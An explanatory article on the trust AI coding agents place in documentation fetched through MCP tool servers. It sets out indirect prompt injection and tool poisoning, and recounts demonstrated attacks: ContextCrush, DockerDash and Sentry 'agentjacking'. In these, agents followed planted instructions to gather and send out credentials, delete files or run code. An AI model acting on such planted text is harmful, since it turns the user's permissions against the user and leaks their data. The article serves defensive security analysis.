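# How far AI agents should trust documentation fetched through tool servers

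## How agents fetch documentation through tool servers

An AI agent is a language model that plans a task and carries it out with tools, such as a shell that runs commands, a file editor or a web client. A developer describes a change to a coding agent, which reads the project, edits files, installs packages and runs tests. To use a software library correctly, the agent needs the library's documentation. It can now get this from a tool server, a program that offers tools or data to agents over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The documentation is added to the same text as the developer's request, and the agent that reads it can run commands and often holds credentials. Anyone who can edit the documentation therefore has some influence over the agent, and the people who use and build agents have to decide how much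 of that influence to accept.

### Why agents look things up

Libraries keep changing after a model's training data ends. When maintainers rename or retire a function in a library's application programming interface (API), a model that learned the old form tends to keep writing it. A model that never learned the function may invent parameters for it. Models can also miss changes made before the cutoff, because most of the code in their training data is older than the change. The AI educator Andrew Ng described an example in *Context for Coding Agents*, the letter with which he launched a documentation tool. He asked Claude Opus 4.6, which he considered possibly the best coding model at the time, to write a call to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model used OpenAI's older chat interface, although the replacement that OpenAI recommends was already a year old.

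Most measurements of how AI models handle outdated APIs concern weaker models. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the API calls GPT-3.5 generated were to deprecated functions, which the maintainers advise against using or plan to remove. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documentation helps. The study asked 11 models to write a short working example for each of 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. When the models got only a brief description of the change, they used the change in about 75% of cases, and 42.55% of the resulting examples ran. With the full API documentation in the prompt, 66.36% ran.

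The models in that test included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind what coding agents use today, and the tested models could not run their examples and fix the errors. The exact rates will not carry over to current agents, but the gain from having the right page, which is why documentation services exist, probably will. Some of the tested models still used the old function when they were given the description of its replacement, which is a small warning against assuming that models always use what they read.

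### Hosts, clients and servers

The software around the model, called its harness, runs the tool calls, prompts the user for approval and sets the standing instructions. In MCP, the **host** is the AI application that the user works in, such as Claude Code or VS Code. For a coding agent, the host and the harness are roughly the same. A **client** is a component of the host that maintains the connection to one server. The **server** is the program that provides the tools, and it may run on the user's machine or a remote one.

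Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates the clients, enforces consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only what it needs for its task, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. These limits protect the user's text from the server, but they do not guard against the text a server returns, which enters the conversation by design.

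*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 agent systems, found support for MCP in eight, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The developers of one system, Pi, reject MCP on principle and advise people to build command-line tools with README files instead. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) compare an MCP server to a software dependency, such as an outside library. They note that with MCP the model decides during the session which functions run and when, whereas in ordinary code the programmer fixes this in advance.

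### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer using Microsoft's Copilot agent in VS Code has connected the Microsoft Learn server, which searches Microsoft's official documentation. In its VS Code guide, Microsoft suggests this as a first server to try because it needs no login or local software. The developer asks the agent to make a Python script save its output to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

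The client asks the server for its tools with a *tools/list* message. (Until the July 2026 revision of the protocol, an opening handshake came first.) The server returns each tool's name, description and parameter schema. The host then combines the tools from all connected servers into a single registry that the model can consult, as the Model Context Protocol overview explains. The model's context, which is all the text it can take into account when it produces its next output, now contains the developer's request and a list of possible actions.

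The model picks the search tool and writes a query about storing files in Azure from Python. The host intercepts the request, asks the developer for approval if its settings require that, and has the client send the server a *tools/call* message. The server returns titles, passages and links, which the host adds to the conversation. The model then chooses the most promising link and calls a second tool to fetch the full article, which also goes into the context.

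Suppose the article names a package to install and gives a code sample. The agent adapts the sample, edits the developer's script, installs the package through its shell tool and runs the script to see whether it works. If it does, the developer has a working upload and may never have opened the article.

The documentation server only returned text, and the agent did the editing and installing on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. A remote server without access to local files can still affect them through an agent that treats its text as guidance.

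Some newer systems shorten the exchange by having the model write one program that calls several tools in an isolated environment, so that only the final result enters the context (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*). This saves a lot of space when condensing a large data file. It seems to add little safety to a documentation lookup, because the final result is likely to be the documentation itself or an extract from it.

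### What the model reads and what the user sees

A model uses text from a tool server at three points, according to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026). It uses tool descriptions when it plans, parameter descriptions when it fills in a call, and results when it decides what to do next. Shaikh and Montaruli examined 12 frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that the frameworks pass all of this text into the model's context word for word, without validating it.

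A tool's description can instruct the model as well as describe the tool. Context7, a documentation service run by the software company Upstash, has a tool for querying documentation. Its description, as copied in *Query Documentation* on the server registry Glama, consists largely of orders to the model. The model must first call another tool to find the right library, and it must not call this one more than three times per question. These orders are not malicious. Microsoft (2026) reports from running its Learn server that descriptions work like user manuals for the model and that small changes of wording can noticeably alter how often agents use a tool. Its engineers therefore keep revising the descriptions, and clients pick up the new wording when a session refreshes. A server's operator can thus change the instructions an agent reads after the user has connected the agent to the server.

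The user sees much less than the agent does. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven MCP clients in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* and found that users typically do not see the complete tool descriptions while the agent works, though some products show them on a settings page during set-up. Tool results are easier to find. In VS Code, the user can expand any tool call to inspect its inputs and output, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*. But the user has to click to see them and, in practice, read a page of documentation that the agent was supposed to read for them.

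Approval prompts also let users see a tool call before it runs. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. It leaves the interface to the makers of each host. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% wait for the user's approval before running a tool. The rest run any tool the user has enabled when the model requests it. The sample gives a project with ten stars the same weight as a product with millions of users, so it describes what developers build rather than what most people use. In VS Code, for example, the permission level and the user's saved approvals determine whether a call triggers a prompt.

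Asking the user to approve a documentation lookup would not help much, because the approval prompt shows the query and the risk is in the text that comes back. The user is more likely to catch a bad page one step later, when the agent asks to install the package the page recommended, but only if the user knows which package is correct.

### Who can write the documentation

A server's operator writes its tool descriptions, but other people may have written the documentation it returns. Who can write it varies by documentation service.

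Some vendors serve their own documentation. Microsoft's Learn server, the example used earlier, launched in June 2025 and, according to Microsoft's release notes, left preview that November. Google opened a similar server in February 2026. *Introducing the Developer Knowledge API and MCP Server* (Kuras, 2026) presents it as a replacement for outdated training data and fragile web scraping. In both cases, one company controls the server and the text, so an outsider would have to get into the company's systems or publishing process to change what agents read. Anthropic lists Microsoft's server in its directory but does not guarantee it. The entry, *Microsoft Learn*, warns that Anthropic cannot verify that developers' tools will work as intended or stay the same.

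Context7 is an aggregator that indexes the documentation of many separate projects, including ones users submit. An agent first looks up a library by name and gets a list of matching sources, then queries one of them. *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (Upstash, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with a search for the web framework Next.js, which returned both the documentation from Vercel, the framework's developer, and a copy under another account. The copy had the same quality score and slightly more code snippets, and its submitter had described it as the most trustable source. Upstash then added a reputation score, based on factors such as the account's age and followers, and it scans submissions for planted instructions. It still warns in the Context7 README that it cannot guarantee the accuracy or security of all the documentation. The model has to choose between the original and the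 copy based on the scores and the submitter's own description.

Context Hub, the tool that Ng launched, relies on community contributions. Its documentation consists of text files in a public repository, according to the copy of its README at Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub*, and Ng invites the providers of popular tools to add their own. In a follow-up letter, *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, he reported that contributions were already coming in after a week. Agents can save notes on gaps they find in the documentation, and Ng plans to let them share these notes with each other, which would make agents possible authors too. Context Hub works through a command-line program rather than an MCP server, but this makes little difference to trust because the text enters the agent's context either way.

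Aggregators and community registries are not clearly distinct, and Upstash itself describes the projects in Context7 as community-contributed. For any service, the useful questions are how many people could change a page before an agent reads it and whether anyone checks their changes.

### Injection, and the kinds of evidence for it

The main worry about this channel is **indirect prompt injection**, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will later read, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. Felendler and colleagues point out that this attacker, unlike one who types a direct injection, never interacts with the model, and that the attack starts when the model processes the text during ordinary work. If the instructions are in a tool's own description, the attack is called tool poisoning.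 Poisoned documentation differs slightly because it need not contain any instruction to the model. An otherwise accurate page that names the wrong package can be enough.

Published reports about such attacks vary widely in what they establish. A **vulnerability** is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. People can disagree about whether a weakness counts as one. For example, Shaikh and Montaruli reported the lack of validation to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

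A **demonstration** is an attack that researchers carry out to show that a weakness is real, with no known criminal use. The flaw that researchers exposed in Context7 falls into this category, as do laboratory experiments. These experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent followed the planted instructions. That rate depends on how a study defines success. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 2,113 successful runs in their tests and sorted them by how far the attack got. In 64.9% of them, the evidence showed only that the agent had issued the harmful tool call. In 23.0%, it had contacted the attacker's address, and in 12.1% the researchers confirmed that secret data had arrived there. A study that counts the tool call alone as success can report a high rate without showing that any data would leave the machine.

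An **incident** is an event that affected real users or organisations. Unlike a laboratory test, it shows that somebody thought the attack worth trying and that an ordinary set-up failed to stop it. It is little guide to how common such attacks are, since nobody knows how many attempts failed. A shortage of known incidents is also hard to interpret, because an attack through documentation becomes known only if someone notices the harm, traces it to a page that an agent read in passing, and makes it public.

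## Why an agent cannot treat documentation as mere data

Security advice for agents usually starts from the rule that text returned by a tool is information and never a command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives instructions inside tool outputs no authority by default and requires the model to treat them "as information rather than instructions to follow". This works well for much of what an agent reads. If an agent is summarising customer reviews and one contains an instruction to praise the product, the agent loses nothing by ignoring it, because the user never wanted the agent to take instructions from reviewers.

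Documentation consists largely of instructions, and the user wants the agent to follow many of them. A setup guide, for example, gives steps for installing a package, changing a setting and running a command. An agent that refused to follow those steps because the guide came through a tool could not finish the job.

### Three instructions that test the rule

The developer in the earlier example asked for a script that saves its output to Azure. If the agent fetches a page with an instruction to install a certain package, and installs it, then whoever wrote the page has chosen whose code runs on the developer's machine. A defender of the rule can fairly say that the agent only combined a fact from the page (the upload function is in this package) with a command from the user (make the upload work), but that distinction gives the developer little protection.

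Now suppose the page says to add a tool server to the agent's configuration. This may be the whole task if the developer asked to connect the agent to Azure, but if they asked only for an upload script, the server is something the vendor would like them to have and they didn't request. The change also outlasts the task, because the new server's tool descriptions will enter the agent's context in later sessions, and the server's operator can change them at any time.

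A troubleshooting page might also include the instruction "send us your log file". The vendor may have a good reason to ask, since support staff need details of a fault to diagnose it. But logs can contain customer data or passwords, and a developer who asked the agent to fix an error has not agreed to send them to anyone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives a similar case, in which a user asks about a tax credit and the assistant finds a page recommending a verification link that would include the user's social security number and income in the web address. The assistant should ignore the link and look for an official source.

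The rule gives the same answer in all three cases, but a sensible human assistant would probably install the package, ask about the server and keep the log file.

### Authenticity, accuracy and authority

Trusting a page can mean believing that it really comes from the vendor (**authenticity**), that its advice is right and safe (**accuracy**), or that it is entitled to direct the agent beyond what the user asked for (**authority**). A page can easily have one of these properties without the others.

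An authentic page can be wrong, for instance because the vendor changed the product and forgot to update the page. Unofficial pages can also be accurate. The copy of the Next.js documentation that turned up in Context7 under another account may have matched the original word for word when somebody submitted it, but that person had no duty to keep it accurate.

Authenticity is harder to establish than it looks. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically or to show that nobody has altered their content. Trust rests on the server's web address or its location on disk. The right address shows where the text came from but not who last edited it.

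In OpenAI's example of a compromised wiki, the page has authority but lacks the other two. A user tells the assistant to follow the IT department's new security procedures on the company wiki. The user has given the page authority, and the address is correct. But an attacker has changed the procedures to include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrator access.

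Genuine, accurate text can also go beyond the user's request without any attacker being involved. Some projects now write openly for agents. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes two that use AGENTS.md, the file that coding agents read as standing guidance, to catch contributions nobody has reviewed. NetworkManager, which handles network connections on Linux, tells agents to include a rare word in every commit message and review reply they write, and its automated checks search for that word. In systemd, another core Linux project, an agent that changes a source file must add a note to the top of the README, and a person has to delete the note before submitting the change.

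Both instructions come from the real maintainers, and neither contains bad advice, but they serve the maintainers and may embarrass the user whose agent obeys them. Arguably, a project may set conditions for contributions, and anyone who submits a patch accepts them. This argument seems fair for systemd's note, which the user is meant to find, but it is less convincing for a word that works only if the user overlooks it. Context7's instructions about how often to call its tool are modest by comparison, since they concern only the use of Context7.

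### The confused deputy

When a page leads an agent to install a harmful package or send out a log, the agent uses the user's permissions for someone else's purpose. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. The article tells a "nearly true story" about a company that rented out computer time. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for the debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the company let it write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

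The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Checking against a list of forbidden file names would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and the list would have needed constant revision. Hardy proposed using a **capability**, a token that identifies a file and grants access to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file, but they could not direct it to the billing file because they would have no capability for that file.

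A coding agent that follows documentation has the same problem. The page specifies which package to install, and the user's account gives the agent permission to install packages. Hardy considered it a sign of poor design when a program learned *what* to act on by one route and got *permission* to act by another. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on project documentation, calls a closely related problem the "Trusted Executor Dilemma".

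Capabilities would help a good deal. If the user gives the agent access to only one project folder and one narrow credential, the agent can't use anything else, whatever instructions a page contains. Capabilities would help much less with the choice of package, because the user would have to know a package's name to grant permission for it, and that name is what the agent went to look up.

### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

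Programmers have dealt with systems that confuse data with commands before. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a web form. The site pastes the form's contents into its own command, and the database runs the result. The standard fix is the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database cannot interpret the text as a command.

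No such repair exists for language models, argues David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He explains that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions internally, but only predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from the text it is given. Developers can mark some passages as data or train the model to give them less weight. Both make an injection less likely to work, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in those passages. He therefore prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", whose designers should expect some attacks to succeed and limit what those attacks can achieve.

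Part of this argument may become outdated, because it depends on how current models work, and training does improve them. OpenAI reports that teaching models to rank instructions by trust level made them more robust to injections in tool outputs. People disagree about how reassuring such gains are. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", is deeply suspicious of products that advertise a high detection rate. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

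Documentation poses a further difficulty that better training would not remove, because a setup guide has to contain commands. Even a model that knew exactly which words came from the guide would still have to work out which of its commands the user wanted carried out. By contrast, a form that asks for a surname never has a good reason to contain a database command, so the database can safely treat everything in it as data. The same is true of David C's example, a job applicant's CV with hidden text telling the recruiter's system to approve it.

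### What model developers tell their models to do

In its 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI ranks sources of instructions in a Chain of Command. The company's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developers who build on the model, the users, and a set of default guidelines. Tool outputs rank below all of these and have no authority of their own, but a user or developer can delegate some authority to them.

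Users often do this without saying so. When a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, OpenAI expects it to act on the instructions in AGENTS and README files and on relevant code comments. For other instructions in tool outputs, the model has to use its judgement:

- It ignores those that are clearly unrelated to the task.
- It follows those that are clearly intended and low in risk.
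- It asks the user about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise it makes its best guess and prominently states the assumption in its answer.

The model should also consider where the text came from and how much the user is likely to know about it. OpenAI says an AGENTS.md file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. Documentation from a tool server presumably falls in between. OpenAI recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool to judge how far to trust it. One description of the tool would not be enough for a service like Context7, which mixes vendors' own pages with pages from strangers.

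In the wiki example, the model should notice the odd instructions and ask the user to confirm them. This is a fairly easy test, because turning off two-factor authentication would alarm most people. If the page instead named the wrong package, the error would be harder to notice, because the page would look like any other. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about many of the examples OpenAI added to the Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz writes that their answers are overdetermined, so they do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

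Mowshowitz finds the ranking "fundamentally unchanged" in the new version. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, while the 2025 version mentioned it only as one way for a model to end up with the wrong goal. OpenAI also moved the section on controlling side effects from the fixed rules to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. The old section included advice to consider how trustworthy a tool is, and whatever it connects to, before calling it.

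Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. For documentation, the difference may matter less than it seems, because the Spec also leaves the hard cases to the model's judgement. The Spec is also a statement of aims, and OpenAI said in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

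### The lethal trifecta

Since a model's judgement will sometimes fail, David C and Willison both put more weight on what the agent can do. Willison's **lethal trifecta** is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting the data and sending it out, but this theft fails if the agent lacks any one of them.

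A documentation server can expose a coding agent to attack even though it only returns text that is usually public. The agent often already has private data, in the form of source code and credentials, and a shell with internet access. The documentation can add the third element of an attack, untrusted content that tells the agent to send that data out. Willison objects that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and that no vendor can protect them from the combination. He reports that in 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity, using a poisoned integration guide.

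A documentation lookup can also leak data, because a query to a remote server sends text off the machine. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible route for stolen data.

He advises people who mix their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. That is hard to follow with a coding agent, which needs to read the code, look things up and download packages. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent with no secrets to steal can still copy an insecure setting from a bad page into a product that the developer later ships.

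### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation helps show why permissions matter so much. The expected loss from one fetch is the chance that the page is poisoned, times the chance that the agent complies, times the damage if it does. To use invented figures, if one fetched page in 10,000 is poisoned and the agent complies half the time, one fetch in 20,000 ends in a successful attack.

| What the agent can reach | Damage from one successful attack | Expected loss per fetch (agent complies 50% of the time) | Expected loss per fetch (agent complies 5% of the time) |
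| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A disposable container with no credentials | $200 | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| A developer's laptop with personal credentials | $20,000 | $1 | $0.10 |
| The same laptop with credentials for the company's live systems | $2,000,000 | $100 | $10 |

Halving any factor halves the loss, but the factors differ in how much they can change and who can change them. In this example, switching to a model that is ten times harder to fool cuts the largest loss from $100 to $10. Keeping the old model and removing the credentials for live systems cuts it to $1. The user can remove the credentials today, and this works however persuasive the page is. The model's compliance depends partly on the attacker's wording. The user can only guess at the share of poisoned pages, though choosing a vendor's own service over an open registry probably lowers it.

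In August 2026, Willison endorsed running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their outgoing connections, monitoring them, and keeping credentials out of their reach. This advice mostly addresses the damage term.

The formula ignores that attackers have more reason to poison pages that privileged agents read, so the chance of poisoning probably rises with the possible damage. An average of $100 per fetch means 19,999 fetches that cost nothing and one that costs $2 million, not a steady running cost. The figure for the container is too low if the developer ships what the agent wrote there, because a container protects the developer's machine from a bad package but not the customers who later run the product.

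### The cost of distrust

The natural reply is that an agent that distrusts all documentation is useless, because it would go back to writing code from memory, including outdated functions. Developers have also copied commands from web pages for decades without being told to stop reading them.

One of the strictest proposals is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. David C calls this idea, which came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, "attractively simple". It suits email, because a stranger who writes to someone should not gain the use of that person's tools. But it would prevent most of the work agents do with documentation. A contributor to a community registry has no right to install software on a reader's machine, so an agent that had read the contributor's page could not install any either. The proposal's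 author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

The reply is a good argument against refusing to read documentation, but it does not justify following every instruction on a page. An agent can trust a page for the name of a function, where a mistake will usually show up as an error. It can check a package name against a second source before installing anything, and wait for the user's explicit agreement before changing its own configuration or sending a file to anyone. The comparison with developers who copy commands is also limited, because those developers have at least looked at the page, and an agent's user may never open it.

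A team can also build distrust into the design of the system, so that less depends on how the agent reads. Felendler and colleagues assume in their threat model that an adversary controls every tool output, including error messages. A team can make the same assumption when it decides which credentials an agent will hold and which addresses it can reach, and then let the agent read whatever it needs. Researchers have also proposed designs that separate planning from reading. If a system still cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that it may not be a good use for a language model. An agent that holds credentials for live systems and reads pages that anyone can edit may well be such a case.

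## Flaws demonstrated in services that feed agents

Until February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could register a library on Context7 and write instructions that the service would pass to coding agents along with the library's documentation. The feature made sense because maintainers often know which mistakes agents make with their code and want to prevent them. But Context7 delivered the instructions exactly as the library's owner wrote them.

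Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found this flaw and named it ContextCrush. Researchers have also taken over agents through text from Docker and the error tracker Sentry. Most people who publish such findings work for security companies, which benefit from alarming results. The flaws are real, since the operators fixed or at least acknowledged them, but the adjectives and percentages used to describe them call for more caution.

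### ContextCrush

Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes how an attacker could register a library, put harmful rules in its custom instructions field, and wait for a developer's agent to look the library up. The attacker would not have to contact the developer or break into anything.

Context7's two tools are read-only, so a cautious user could have approved them without much thought. In Noma's test, an agent that had set out only to look up documentation used its other tools to search for files that hold credentials, send their contents to a repository that stood in for an attacker's, and delete local files. The planted rules presented the deletion as a clean-up task.

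OpenAI's advice to consider where a text came from would have been hard to apply here, because Context7 sent the rules and the documentation in the same response.

Noma reported the flaw to Upstash, which runs Context7, on 18 February 2026. Upstash started work the next day and deployed a repair on 23 February that sanitises the rules and adds other safeguards. Noma published its findings on 5 March. The repair was quick, and there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. Upstash stored the rules on its own servers and could search them for planted instructions. If it did, the lack of known attacks is more reassuring than it would be for pages scattered across the web.

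Infosecurity Magazine reports that the service has around 50,000 GitHub stars and more than eight million downloads. These figures are a poor guide to how many people were at risk, because download counts usually include repeated and automated installations, and a poisoned entry could reach only developers whose agents looked up that library.

The demonstration also doesn't establish how often agents would have obeyed. One agent did so in a test, but different models or stricter approval settings might have changed the result. Noma did not poison the entry of a library that people already used. An attacker with a new library would still have had to get agents to choose it, and one targeting users of a famous library would have needed control of its entry or a convincing imitation.

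### How a new library can look established

Context7 helps agents choose between similar libraries by scoring them. Shannon, in *Quality and Safety in Context7*, explains the scores from the operator's side.

| Score or label | What goes into it | What it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust score for a code repository | The owner's number of repositories, total stars, account age, activity, followers and completeness of profile | The library's rank when agents search |
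| Trust score for a website | Use of encryption, presentation, domain authority, and links from other sites | The same |
| Benchmark score | How well the documentation answers questions a developer might ask | Which of several similar libraries comes first |
| Verified label | A trust score of at least 9, or a place among the 100 most used libraries with a trust score of at least 6, or a claim by the library's owner | A check mark on the website, and later the ranking too, if Context7 carries out its plan |

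The trust score rates the account or website, not the content of the documentation. It is still somewhat useful, because an account with years of activity and thousands of followers is hard to fake and its owner has a reputation to lose. But the score stays high if a thief takes over the account or an honest owner makes a mistake.

The benchmark tests whether the text is useful, so a page could answer every question well and still recommend one harmful package. Owners who claim their library can also update the benchmark questions. Shannon presents this as a way to reflect how developers really use the library, but it also gives owners some influence over their own scores.

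Usage is the easiest of these signals to fake. Noma's researcher earned a "trending" badge for a test library by generating traffic to it. A service like Context7 receives short queries from programs all day, so artificial requests don't stand out as they might on a site with human visitors. The verified label is somewhat protected because heavy use counts only with a trust score of at least 6. Noma argued that an attacker could also manipulate GitHub reputation and trust scores, but its test didn't show how difficult that would be.

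It is also unclear how much a badge would have helped, since the copy of the Next.js documentation had matched the original's score without one. A badge might have less effect on a model than on a developer browsing the website, who would then name the library in a prompt.

Context7 lets a team specify which public libraries its agents may reach. A team that uses thirty libraries could allow only those and ignore the trust scores of all the others, though its work would be interrupted whenever somebody wanted a new one. This setting would have stopped an attacker who registered an unknown library, but it gives no protection if the entry for one of the thirty starts serving harmful content.

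### What Context7 filters now

According to Shannon, Context7's detector scans submissions in two passes to block dangerous documentation while letting harmless submissions through. Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* adds that a classifier checks each chunk of content for injection attempts and malware-related patterns before the service indexes it. Context7 leaves out flagged content, reviews it, and updates the detector as attackers change their methods.

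Neither description mentions the owners' custom instructions, the field that Noma abused. The February repair covers them, so some check presumably exists. The two descriptions concern documentation and skills, a newer kind of content made up of files with instructions for an agent on how to carry out a procedure. Context7 built a separate detector for skills because they differ from ordinary documentation in structure and intent.

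Harmful text is even harder to detect in custom instructions than in documentation. A detector for documentation can treat a sentence addressed to the AI model as suspicious, since a normal manual has few of them. Custom instructions are all addressed to the model, so a filter has to separate helpful orders, such as using the new client instead of the old one, from harmful orders in the same field and tone. An order to send credentials somewhere is obviously harmful, but a harmful order to prefer a certain package is hard to tell from a legitimate one.

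Context7 doesn't publish a detection rate or false alarm rate in either account, so outsiders can't tell how much the filter catches. A page that merely names the wrong package might well get through. Researchers have tried such pages on Context Hub.

### One flaw with two severity scores

In August 2026, nearly six months after the repair, ContextCrush received a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), lists the flaw as affecting Context7 up to version 2.1.2. The company VulnCheck supplied the entry's description and severity score. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits the discovery to Eli Ainhorn, a researcher at Noma.

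VulnCheck rated the flaw 6.4 out of 10 (medium), and NVD had not added its own assessment when it published the entry. A day later, Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) gave the score as 9 (critical). The vulnerability feed CraftedSignal also lists a 9 and marks the flaw as not exploited.

The two scores probably reflect the same judgement under two versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). VulnCheck used version 4.0 and judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network with an ordinary account, while the developer would only have to work as normal. It rated the harm to Context7 itself as none and the harm to other systems as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 scores these two kinds of harm separately and gives less weight to harm to other systems. The older version 3.1 has a single set of impact ratings, based on whichever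 system suffers most, which here is the developer's machine.

Putting VulnCheck's judgements into the version 3.1 formula gives an impact term of about 6.05 and an exploitability term of about 2.27. The formula adds the two, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the harm spreads beyond the flawed system, and rounds up to 9.0.

A documentation service that returns harmful text is usually not harmed itself, so flaws of this kind will tend to score medium on the newer scale. A company that repairs critical flaws first could leave these medium-scored flaws unfixed for weeks, even though they can lead to the theft of developers' credentials.

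The version number in the CVE entry may also mislead, because it refers to software that developers install, whereas Infosecurity Magazine describes the repair as a change to the platform. If Upstash now cleans the rules before sending them, an old installation probably receives clean rules too. A hosted service can also become unsafe again while the installed version stays the same. CVE entries therefore suit packaged software better than they suit a service whose text changes every day.

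### DockerDash

In 2025 Noma found that an attacker could take over Docker's AI assistant, Ask Gordon, by planting instructions in a single label on a Docker image. Noma named the flaw DockerDash. An image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and whoever builds it can attach labels, which are short notes that usually record details such as the version or the maintainer. Ask Gordon reads these labels when it helps a user with an image.

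In Cloud Native Now's *Noma Security Identifies Security Flaw in Docker AI Assistant*, Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, described the attack in three stages. The assistant reads the label and interprets the instruction in it. It then passes the instruction to Docker's MCP gateway, which connects the assistant to its tools, and a tool carries it out. None of the three components checked the label, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon*.

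The outcome depended on what the assistant was allowed to do. In cloud and command-line use, the attacker could run code. In Docker Desktop, the graphical version, Ask Gordon had read-only permissions, but the same label could still make it gather information about the user's systems and send it out. With Context7, only the tools that fetched the text were read-only, and the agent using them could do more. Restricting the assistant itself to reading, as Docker Desktop did, doesn't prevent data theft if there is any way to send the data out.

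Intelligibberish's *DockerDash*, a secondary account, dates Noma's report to 17 September 2025, Docker's confirmation to 13 October and the repair to 6 November. It also mentions a second research team that found a different way to make the assistant act against its user. In the repaired version, Docker Desktop 4.50.0, Ask Gordon stopped accepting picture URLs from users' content and began asking for confirmation before running any MCP tool, according to Blueinfy's *DockerDash* (2026). The first change blocks a common way to leak data, because loading a picture sends a request to its host and the URL can carry stolen data.

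Blueinfy calls these changes a first step and wants systems to validate all the context an AI reads. This is hard to build because a label is free text, and a program that could reliably recognise harmful instructions in free text would have solved prompt injection in general. Docker's repair is more modest and probably more dependable, because it requires a person's approval before the assistant acts, even if a label has fooled it. Docker has kept this approach. *Gordon*, its documentation for the current assistant, states that the assistant "proposes every action before executing". Researchers have tested how well people judge such proposals.

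Docker could make this repair because it builds both the assistant and the gateway. Upstash builds neither Claude Code nor Cursor, so it can clean the text it sends but cannot control what an agent does next.

DockerDash is weaker evidence about coding agents in general, because it concerns one assistant connected to one gateway, and another agent might ignore the same label. The victim also had to ask about the attacker's image, though a careful user would look at an unfamiliar image before running it. Still, labels closely resemble documentation, since in both cases a publisher describes its software and the agent takes the description as a guide.

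### Agentjacking

Sentry collects reports of errors from running software. Websites that use it contain a public key so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can use this key to submit reports, but not to read them. Sentry also offers a tool server that lets a developer's agent fetch the reports and work on them. In June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that specialises in securing AI agents, demonstrated an attack it called agentjacking, in which a stranger submits a false report.

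The false report contained advice that looked like Sentry's own guidance on resolving the error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with open errors, the agent read the advice and ran the recommended code with the developer's permissions. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that 2,388 organisations were exposed and that more than 100 agents acted on the false reports.

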